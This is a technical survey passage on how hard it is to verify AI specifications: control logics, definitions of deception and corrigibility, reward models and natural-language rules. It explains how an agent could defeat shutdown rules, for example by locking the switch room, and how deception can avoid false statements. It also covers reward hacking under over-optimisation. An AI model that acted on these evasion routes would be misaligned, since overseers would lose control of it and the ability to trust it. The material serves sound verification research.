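Both classes lie between P and PSPACE. If interacting components also describe the states, the complexity is higher still. Deciding whether one side can force an outcome is then EXPTIME-complete, even when the two sides take turns.

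Laroussinie and colleagues assume that everyone sees the whole state. Memory then makes no difference in ATL, because a group that has a strategy also has one that depends only on the current state. Memory can matter when an overseer sees only part of the state. Suppose a control panel has two buttons, only one of which gives the overseer back control, and the display doesn't show which. An overseer who could see the hidden state would press the right one. Without that information or memory, the overseer always presses the same button and may never regain control. With memory, the overseer can try one button and then the other, unless a wrong press locks the panel.

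These differences affect the cost:

- With partial observation and no memory, a strategy is a table with one move for each thing that a person can observe. An algorithm can guess a table for each reachable state and check it, so the rule about control is in NP.
- If one person has memory, the algorithm has to track which states are consistent with what that person has seen. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets.
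- If several people see different things and each remembers only their own observations, the problem is undecidable in general. The same difficulty arises in distributed synthesis, the problem of constructing several processes that each see only part of the input. Finkbeiner cites Pnueli and Rosner's 1990 proof that this problem is undecidable.

Checking a rule about control that assumes full observation may take little computation and still give false assurance, because the strategy the check finds could depend on facts that the AI can hide.

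No rule about single runs can ensure that people remain able to switch an agent off, because such a rule stays true when the agent removes some of people's options. For example, an agent can satisfy the rule "whenever someone presses the off switch, people have control at the next step" by locking the door to the switch room so that nobody can press the switch.

### Not causing false beliefs

Epistemic logic adds an operator K for knowledge. A person knows a fact if it is true on every run that looks the same to that person up to the present. For example, the formula G(danger → K danger) requires the person to know about every danger. Two copies of the system are enough to check this rule, because it fails exactly when two runs look the same to the person up to some moment at which one contains a danger and the other doesn't.

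Requiring that people not know something, such as a secret, is harder. For every run with the secret, there must be a run without it that looks the same to them, so the formula alternates between "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers. HyperLTL can't express everything in epistemic temporal logic, but HyperQPTL can, because it also quantifies over atomic propositions. Model checking HyperQPTL is still decidable.

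Knowledge isn't enough to define deception, however. A known fact is always true, so K can't describe a false belief, and people can lack knowledge without believing anything false. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that uses causal models of games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) summarise it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*:

- Belief: an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false.
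- Intention: an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose an alternative policy.
- Deception: agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S doesn't believe it.

In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S can defend or retreat, and T sees this choice but not S's strength. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gains 2 by defending, compared with 1 for retreating and being attacked.

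If S is weak, its behaviour meets all three conditions for deception. T falsely believes that S is strong, because T doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. S intends this outcome, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and gain 3. S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak and so fails the second condition for belief.

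S never makes a false statement, so the safety rule "say nothing false" would miss this deception. The definition depends on what S and T would do in situations that never occur, which a log of the game doesn't contain.

Sahbane and colleagues test for deception by checking every setting, or combination of hidden facts. This gives exact answers, but 30 yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion settings, and the algorithm has to evaluate beliefs and intentions in each one. They acknowledge that the test may be intractable for realistic problems.

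A simpler rule forbids S from influencing T's decision at all. In the first game, training S under this rule made it honest. In a second game, T must bet on a number that only S can see, and S can gain only by influencing the bet. S learned nothing useful there under the same rule, because the rule forbids teaching T as well as deceiving it. Training with the full deception test produced the best honest policy in both games.

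| Requirement | Language | Cost as the system grows |
|---|---|---|
| Act only after approval | LTL with "always" and "once" | NLOGSPACE |
| Eventually stop after an order | LTL with "always" and "eventually" | NLOGSPACE |
| Same behaviour unobserved, deterministic agent | HyperLTL with "for all" | NLOGSPACE |
| Same behaviour unobserved, random agent | HyperLTL with one alternation | PSPACE |
| People can regain control, full observation | ATL | P |
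| People can regain control, separate observations and memories | ATL with partial observation | Undecidable |
| No deception | Causal games | Exponential in the number of hidden facts for the exhaustive test |

### Corrigibility

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi combines several of these requirements into one formal definition, based on criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent and a human interact in rounds. In each round, the agent can act, ask for approval or shut down. A meter between 0 and 1 records how much control people have lost. The agent is corrigible if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

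1. If either side chooses shutdown, the system shuts down permanently.
2. The agent never disables, hides or presses the off switch, and none of its moves increases the expected loss of control compared with doing nothing.
3. Every agent it creates meets the first three conditions as well.
4. Within these limits, the agent pursues its task as well as possible.

The shutdown condition is a safety property. The condition on loss of control compares the expected values of different moves, so a single run can't show whether the agent meets it. Checking that the agent pursues the task as well as possible means comparing its policy with every other permitted policy. If we kept only the safety conditions, an agent that does nothing would pass.

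Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate this definition. Given any program P, one can construct an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if P halts. Deciding whether such agents are safe would solve the halting problem. The specification stays fixed, and the proof would work equally well for "never delete the log", so the undecidability comes from allowing arbitrary programs as agents.

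With a finite horizon of H rounds and finitely many possible outcomes per round, the problem becomes decidable because an algorithm can check every run of that length. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that, for horizons of polynomial length, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

The proof doesn't support this claim. Its algorithm samples runs and accepts the agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4, so it would almost certainly accept an agent that violates the rule in one run out of 1,000. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero is coNP-hard. An agent could choose random truth values for a 3-SAT formula and violate the rule only if they satisfy the formula. If just one of 2⁴⁰ combinations satisfies it, a violation occurs about once in a trillion runs.

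Sampling can still give statistical evidence. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, we can be about 95% confident that the probability of a violation per run is below one in 1,000. This assumes that the tester can recognise a violation in a single run. That is easy if an agent ignores a shutdown order, but an increase in the expected loss of control may not be visible.

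## Reward functions and learned reward models as specifications

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward acts as the specification, because it determines which behaviour counts as good. It can be a function that a programmer writes over the states and actions of an environment, or a neural network trained on human judgements, which developers often use to train language models. A hand-written function is easy to check but limited in what it can express. A learned reward model can score almost any behaviour, but checking a system against it is as hard as analysing a neural network.

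### Rewards that depend only on the current step

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state. A policy chooses an action in each state. A Markov reward function R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The return of a run is

R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

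where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a simple specification is that this value must reach some threshold. On an explicit description this is easy to check, because the values satisfy one linear equation per state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if these policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. Their main counterexample works like "exclusive or". Suppose an agent sends a design for review and then sends the code for review. Auditors A and B are both available each time, and the rule is that the same auditor must not review both. The acceptable policies are AB and BA. If R₁ is the reward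 for the first choice and R₂ the reward for the second, then

value(AB) + value(BA) = R₁(A) + γR₂(B) + R₁(B) + γR₂(A) = value(AA) + value(BB)

If AB and BA were both better than AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express this rule, although the short LTL formula A ↔ X B can.

There are two ways around this. The programmer can add the first auditor's name to the state, which makes the system larger. Or the specification can use several rewards, each with its own threshold. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the auditors, two rewards are enough, one that pays 1 whenever A does a review and one that pays 1 whenever B does. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9 for each, only the acceptable policies pass:

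| Policy | Return for A | Return for B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| BA | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| AA | 1.9 | 0 | No |
| BB | 0 | 1.9 | No |

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It writes the comparisons as a linear program, and needs to compare the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. It runs in polynomial time, but its input includes a list of the acceptable policies, which can be very long. With three actions, four states allow 81 deterministic policies and 20 states allow about 3.5 billion. If the reward can take only finitely many values, the problem is NP-hard.

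The counterexamples are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Trade-offs, risk and what remains possible

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward has to rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward can always make one particular deterministic policy optimal, for example by giving 1 for the policy's chosen action in each state and 0 for any other. But training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

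Under the stricter definition, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It therefore cannot express "safety first, then usefulness", where no gain in usefulness makes up for any loss of safety. If safety has a weight of 1,000, a policy that loses 0.001 of safety and gains more than 1 in usefulness scores higher. With a larger weight, the same gain can outweigh only a smaller loss, but randomising between actions can make the loss arbitrarily small. For a finite list of deterministic policies, a large enough weight does keep safety first, but how large it must be depends on the environment.

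Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A person might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and all sequences of states and actions are possible, no second reward function can fix this by ranking runs in the same order but compressing high returns. Two Markov rewards that rank all runs the same way can then differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor.

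The third limit concerns requirements about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a programmer can penalise every state from which no path leads back, but finding these states requires the same computation as model checking the CTL formula AG EF start. In a different environment, the same penalties may fall on the wrong states. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward exists for each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the requirement doesn't depend on which transitions are possible. The requirement "people can always regain control" has the same difficulty.

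### Reward machines

A reward machine adds memory to the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite automaton that reads events in the environment and selects a reward function for each of its states. Their example is an agent that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations:

1. The machine starts in a state that pays nothing and waits for the agent to pick up coffee.
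2. Once the agent has coffee, the machine moves to a second state.
3. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine pays 1 and stops.
4. If the agent breaks a decoration at any point, the machine stops and pays nothing.

Reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up coffee, so the reward depends on the past. The auditor rule needs one state for the start and one for each possible first auditor.

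Pairing each environment state with a state of the reward machine makes the reward Markov again, as in the automata-based method for LTL, so the work of checking grows in proportion to the size of the machine. A reward machine with one state is an ordinary Markov reward. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can't express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place.

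*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways to state an objective and found that reward machines and LTL can each express rankings of policies that the other can't, although both can refer to the order of events. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. Reward machines can't express some objectives in which a tiny change in behaviour makes a large difference.

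For example, suppose an agent deletes its log with a probability of one in a million at each step. Over an infinite run it will almost certainly delete the log eventually, so it satisfies "never delete the log" with probability 0, while an agent that never deletes the log satisfies the rule with probability 1. If the first deletion carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the values of the two agents differ by only about 0.0001.

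Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that reward machines and LTL can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. They leave open the exact trade-off between expressivity and tractability.

### Learning from an LTL objective

A model checker starts with a description of the system, but a learning algorithm usually has to discover the environment's transition probabilities by trial. The standard guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), is that after a known number of samples the learned policy is within ε of the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

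*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "Do not delete the log in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "Never delete the log" does not, because no finite run can confirm it. Checking that second rule on a known system, by contrast, takes only logarithmic memory. A rule that gives each request a ten-step deadline also fails the condition, because new requests can keep arriving forever.

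Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, an agent has two buttons, and each press has an effect with probability p. When a press has an effect, one button moves the agent permanently to a good state and the other moves it permanently to a bad state. The environments differ only in which button leads to the good state. The objective is to reach the good state eventually, and pressing the right button until it has an effect achieves this with probability 1.

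After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The agent can then only guess, so in at least one of the two environments it fails to learn a good policy at least half the time. Keeping the probability of failure down to δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p is one in 1,000 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is always enough. In experiments with existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and found that the number of samples needed rose as p fell.

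LTL is thus harder to use than Markov rewards in two ways. Checking time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and most formulas rule out a finite-sample (PAC) guarantee. Memory doesn't explain the lack of a guarantee, because reward machines have memory too, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that discounted reward machines allow one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and everything after the first 459 steps can add at most 1. A learner can therefore ignore the distant future and lose little return, whereas under an LTL rule a violation after a million steps counts as much as one at the start.

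However, discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose one route always reaches the goal after 100 steps, while another reaches it after one step with probability ½ and otherwise never. Under the LTL objective "eventually reach the goal", the first route is better. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the first route is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the second is worth 0.495.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) avoids discounting with an algorithm that works in stages. A PAC guarantee is possible with a known lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. The algorithm guesses such a bound and halves it at every stage, along with ε and δ. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. But when this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so the user can't tell whether it has happened yet.

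### Checking a policy against a learned reward model

For many tasks, such as giving good advice, nobody knows how to write a reward function by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model R to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train the language model M to produce responses that score well. If R is the specification, the check is:

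for every allowed prompt x, R(x, M(x)) ≥ t

Suppose for now that both are feedforward ReLU networks and that x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The check then turns into an ordinary reachability problem:

1. Run M on x, and add neurons that carry a copy of x forward. Since ReLU(x) = x for these numbers, one neuron per entry and layer is enough.
2. Feed x and M(x) into R, which makes one larger network with a single output.
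3. Ask whether any allowed x produces an output below t.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar reduction. It allows properties to include "specification networks", which capture concepts that are hard to write as formulas. Existing network verifiers can then check these properties.

For a small example, let M have ten inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and five outputs. R takes M's inputs and outputs, 15 numbers in all, and has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The combined network has 160 hidden neurons, but ten of them only copy the input x to R and are always active. The other 150 allow up to 2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ activation patterns. Checking M against a linear limit on its outputs involves at most 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns, so using R as the specification raises the maximum by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

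For ReLU networks, the combined check is still in coNP, like checking M against linear constraints. The two checks differ in expression complexity, where the network is fixed and the specification varies. A fixed network can be checked against a list of linear constraints in time polynomial in the list's length. If M is instead checked against a reward model R, the problem can be hard even when M is a fixed network that outputs its single input unchanged. Checking R(x, M(x)) ≥ t then amounts to analysing R, which is coNP-hard by Froese and colleagues' result on deep networks with a single input. All the hardness comes from the specification, since M only copies its input. If R is one of the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied and M repeats its prompt, the check includes the emptiness problem and is EXPSPACE-hard.

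Scoring every possible text with a reward model is practical only for very short texts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. There were about 256,000 such responses for reward models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. At a million scores per second, scoring all two-token texts with the larger vocabulary would take about 18 hours, and all three-token texts about 530 years.

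The check also assumes that M gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any response can occur. Requiring every possible response to score at least t would then test only R, and almost any reward model would fail. A more useful check would limit the probability of a low score, but the verifier would then have to add up probabilities over a huge number of responses.

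### What a high score guarantees

A passed check proves that M's responses score at least t, but not that people would find them acceptable. Proving that would also require showing that every response scoring at least t is acceptable. No verifier can check this, because nobody has a formal description of what people find acceptable.

The threshold can be arbitrary. The usual training method uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If 5 were added to the score of every response to one prompt, the scores would fit the human comparisons equally well, but a response that had failed the check could now pass. A more meaningful check would require M's response to score at least as high as a reference response to the same prompt.

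*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that ranks two common responses correctly but ranks a rare, worse response above both. The three responses have true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature. If that score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. With a threshold of t = 0.6, a model that always gives the worst response passes the check, and one that always gives the best response fails.

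Training against this reward makes the error worse. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 0.02, the probability of the third response rises from 2% to about 86%. The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.63, but the average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.47.

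Real reward models make this kind of error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will move towards, and a good fit to the existing comparisons doesn't ensure this.

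### Measuring reward-model error

Researchers usually measure a reward model's error by its accuracy on responses that people have already ranked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from new human prompts. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In every category except ties, each case has one good response and three worse ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest.

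Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on this benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench. Much of the drop could come from having to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. The new prompts may also be harder, but the average drop alone doesn't show by how much.

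It is also uncertain how well benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained with them. Malik and colleagues report a high positive correlation for their own benchmark. A benchmark measures average accuracy, however, while the formal check covers every prompt. A perfect score on the 1,763 cases without ties would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate on similar prompts and responses is below about 0.17%.

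Experiments on over-optimisation measure what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward. In a well-known design from 2023, a stronger "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, as training moved the policy away from its starting point, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A stricter threshold on the training score can therefore select a worse policy, because the only policies that reach it may be those trained past the gold score's peak.

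The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The same problem occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

A single accuracy score also doesn't show which behaviours will change. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tries to predict which behaviours an edit to a reward model will make more or less common, and by how much. To test the predictions, the researchers planted preferences for particular features in the reward model's training data, at several strengths and with a placebo for comparison. Such predictions could warn developers about an edit's side effects before training, but only for behaviours they have thought to measure.

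## Natural-language rules as specifications

Developers of language models also write requirements in ordinary prose. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both documents combine general principles with specific rules, and the companies use them in training. A simple rule of this kind is "do not help with serious harm".

Nobody can yet say how hard this rule is to check, because its meaning isn't precise enough. A complexity class describes a set of pairs (M, S) with M ⊨ S, and nobody has defined which pairs belong to the set when S is an English sentence. If a user asks how to open a locked door, it is unclear whether a general answer about locks counts as help, or whether a burglary would be serious enough for the rule to apply. Some inputs therefore have no right answer until someone chooses one, unlike in an undecidable problem, where every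 input has a right answer but no algorithm gives it in every case.

Longer documents have the same problem. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and security, asks what counts as "overwhelming evidence" and where "extremely high stakes" begin, two phrases from Claude's constitution. Definitions help, but they are also made of words, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) stresses that principles can't provide for their own interpretation.

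In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example with Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that two passengers wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the passengers in to protect them. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, without changing the text of the law, it let the passengers out because further confinement might do more harm than good.

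Two common ways to give a rule a definite meaning are to translate it into a program or formula and to prompt a language model with its text. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls these policy-as-code and policy-as-prompt.

### Translating the rule into logic

Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrans*, describe a pipeline from sentence to solver. In their example, an emergency shutdown or an alarm must follow if the temperature is too high and the cooling is offline. The formula is (T ∧ C) → (S ∨ A). The pipeline has four steps:

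1. A language model receives the sentence and a list of permitted symbols, and writes a formula.
2. The model turns the formula back into English, and a program compares the wording with the original. If the two differ too much, the pipeline rejects the translation.
3. An ordinary program converts the formula into clauses.
4. A SAT solver decides whether all the clauses can be true together.

For the rule about harm, the formula could be G ¬(helps ∧ serious). This is a safety property, and checking it on an explicitly described system takes little computation if every state is already labeled for "helps" and "serious".

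The language model can get the structure of the formula wrong. For example, it might write ¬helps ∧ ¬serious, which forbids all help, or require that some reply is harmless instead of every reply. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) catches such errors by testing the formula on concrete cases. A case with one harmless and one harmful reply exposes the wrong quantifier, but passing the tests only shows that the formula is right for the cases tested.

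The labels are a bigger problem for this rule. The formula treats "serious" as a yes-or-no fact and doesn't specify whether losing one's savings is serious or how likely the harm has to be. No solver can detect this gap, because the formula has the right structure whatever its labels mean.

Checking a reply against formal rules also requires deciding which labels apply to it. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a language model to translate a safety policy into logical rules, but the system must then determine from each prompt and response whether the facts in those rules are true. The guarantees of *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against a policy, likewise depend on the formal specification and on trusted inputs. Companies nonetheless use this kind of translation. *VERAFI* (2025) cites Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a deployed example.

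### How accurate the translations are

Liu and colleagues tested their pipeline on 2,100 specifications from the benchmark SatBench, which supplies the symbols and a reference formula for each. The solver's verdict, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, was right for 94.46% of the specifications overall, 99.81% of the satisfiable ones and 89.13% of the unsatisfiable ones. The gap is probably because dropping a condition can make an unsatisfiable specification satisfiable but never makes a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. The 99.81% accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how faithful the translations are.

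The paper also reports how often the formulas were equivalent to the reference, grouped by how similar the retranslated English was to the original:

| Similarity | Specifications | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80–90% | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70–80% | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70% | 552 | 54.1% |

Overall, about 84% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, ten percentage points below the accuracy of the verdicts, so more than 200 formulas must have differed from the reference and still produced the right verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls this "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" and notes that translating back into ordinary language can't reliably detect it. With a similarity threshold of 75%, the pipeline rejects 678 translations, but these gave the right verdict about 95% of the time, as often as the ones it accepts.

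The similarity score only compares words, and "help with serious harm" and "do not help with serious harm" share most of their words. Liu and colleagues say the score doesn't test whether the sentence and the formula mean the same thing. They leave that problem out of scope because several logically different formulas can plausibly fit one description.

Equivalence to a reference can also be too weak a test. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test can equate unrelated mathematical statements. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense, since both follow from the axioms. A company's rule about harm usually has no reference formula to compare against.

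Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a system that turns a policy into a Python program that puts narrow questions to small language models. For the rule about harm, the questions might be "could the requested action injure someone?" and "does the reply make that action easier?", and the program would report a violation if both answers were yes. During development, other models search for cases where the program departs from the policy, and a stronger model labels them. The program's verdicts vary less between runs than those of a single large judge, and one can trace each verdict to particular answers. But the program learns the stronger model's interpretation of the policy, and Mazza and Levi acknowledge that their method gives up formal guarantees.

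### Asking a judge

The other approach is to give the rule's text to a judge J and count a reply as a violation if J labels it one. A human judge can check only a small sample of replies. If J is a language model, checking a prompt x takes one query, to see whether J(rule, x, M(x)) returns "no violation". Checking all prompts means analysing M and J together, as with a learned reward model.

The rule now has a checking complexity, but the specification consists of both the rule's text and the judge, so changing the judge changes the specification.

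He et al. measured how much compliance verdicts depend on the judge by asking five open models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85% of them.

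The judges also differed in how broadly they read the rules. When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, they usually followed the broad one, but for a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", most favored the narrow one. Telling all the judges to use the same interpretive strategy often reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few strategies worked. Five judges can share the same misreading, so agreement doesn't show that they have found the meaning the developer intended.

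### Ambiguous terms and 3-SAT

The reading of one term can restrict the readings of others, and finding a consistent combination is a computational problem. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that a simplified form of this problem is NP-complete. The example is a constitution with three principles, "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy", each with two readings:

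| Term | One reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

Providing what users request requires a record of the conversation, so it can't be combined with "don't record conversations". Actively correcting misconceptions may go against a request, so it requires "serve users' best interests". Five of the eight combinations meet both constraints, four with "serve users' best interests" and one with "provide what users request".

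In general, the problem is to decide whether some combination of readings meets every constraint. Young encodes 3-SAT in it as follows:

1. Each variable xᵢ becomes an ambiguous term tᵢ.
2. The values true and false become the two readings of tᵢ.
3. Each clause becomes a constraint. For x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, the constraint is that t₁ has its "true" reading, t₂ has its "false" reading, or t₃ has its "true" reading.
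4. A statement asserts that some combination of readings of its own terms meets all the constraints.

The statement is true if and only if the 3-SAT formula has a solution. The problem is also in NP, because a proposed combination is quick to check.

The proof is correct, but it essentially restates 3-SAT with the variables renamed. The statement's reference to itself adds no difficulty, because it is the same kind of claim in every instance. The input also contains no AI system, so all the hardness comes from the specification.

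The reduction assumes that someone has already listed the ambiguous terms, their possible readings and the constraints between them. For a real rulebook, making this list may be harder than solving the resulting problem, since nobody has a complete list of what terms like "serious harm" could mean.

NP-hardness also requires constraints that link terms in complicated ways. Each of the two constraints in Young's example links only two terms, and with two readings per term, such constraints form a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved in linear time. Young compares an instruction to find ways in which a response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" to 7-SAT, but a checker can test the seven words one at a time because a response complies only if none of them applies. Young recommends rules that resemble Horn clauses, in which some readings directly imply another,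 so a checker can follow the implications step by step. Young doesn't measure how many published rules already have this structure.

Young also infers that a system can't be fully verifying its interpretation if it answers complex questions within seconds. NP-completeness doesn't imply this, because it sets no minimum time for any particular rulebook. Thirty ambiguous terms with two readings each give about a billion combinations, which a program could try in 18 minutes at a million per second. It would need to do this only once, because the rulebook doesn't change between replies. The inference also depends on NP-hard problems typically needing exponential time in the worst case, which NP-hardness alone doesn't establish.

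Young argues that the worst case matters for safety because attackers look for it. However, the developer writes the rulebook, so attackers can make this problem harder only if their prompts add new terms or constraints.

For safety, it is more useful to ask whether all consistent combinations agree on the terms that matter most. In the example, they disagree on privacy because "serve users' best interests" is compatible with both readings. Young conjectures that this uniqueness problem is complete for DP, the class of problems where the answer is yes exactly when the answer to one NP problem is yes and the answer to another is no.

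The conjecture has a short proof. Take two formulas A and B that share no variables, and require A to hold. Add a term t with two readings, one that also requires B to hold and one that requires nothing more. A consistent combination exists if and only if A has a solution. If A has a solution, all consistent combinations agree on t if and only if B has none. Deciding whether A has a solution and B has none is a standard DP-complete problem.

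### Stress tests of published specifications

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for undetermined cases by experiment. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half.

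Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of a set of more than 300,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000. The researchers designed the scenarios to force trade-offs, so these shares don't apply to ordinary use.

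The answers of five OpenAI models were checked against the Model Spec to find out whether the spec itself was at fault. All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these scenarios seem to have no compliant answer. For example, refusing a request with a possible research use breaks the principle to assume the best intentions, while answering it breaks a safety principle. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed, so the Model Spec gave no reason to prefer one.

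Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged compliance. On 5,000 responses, they flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% as problematic, respectively. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%. Judges that flagged responses at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

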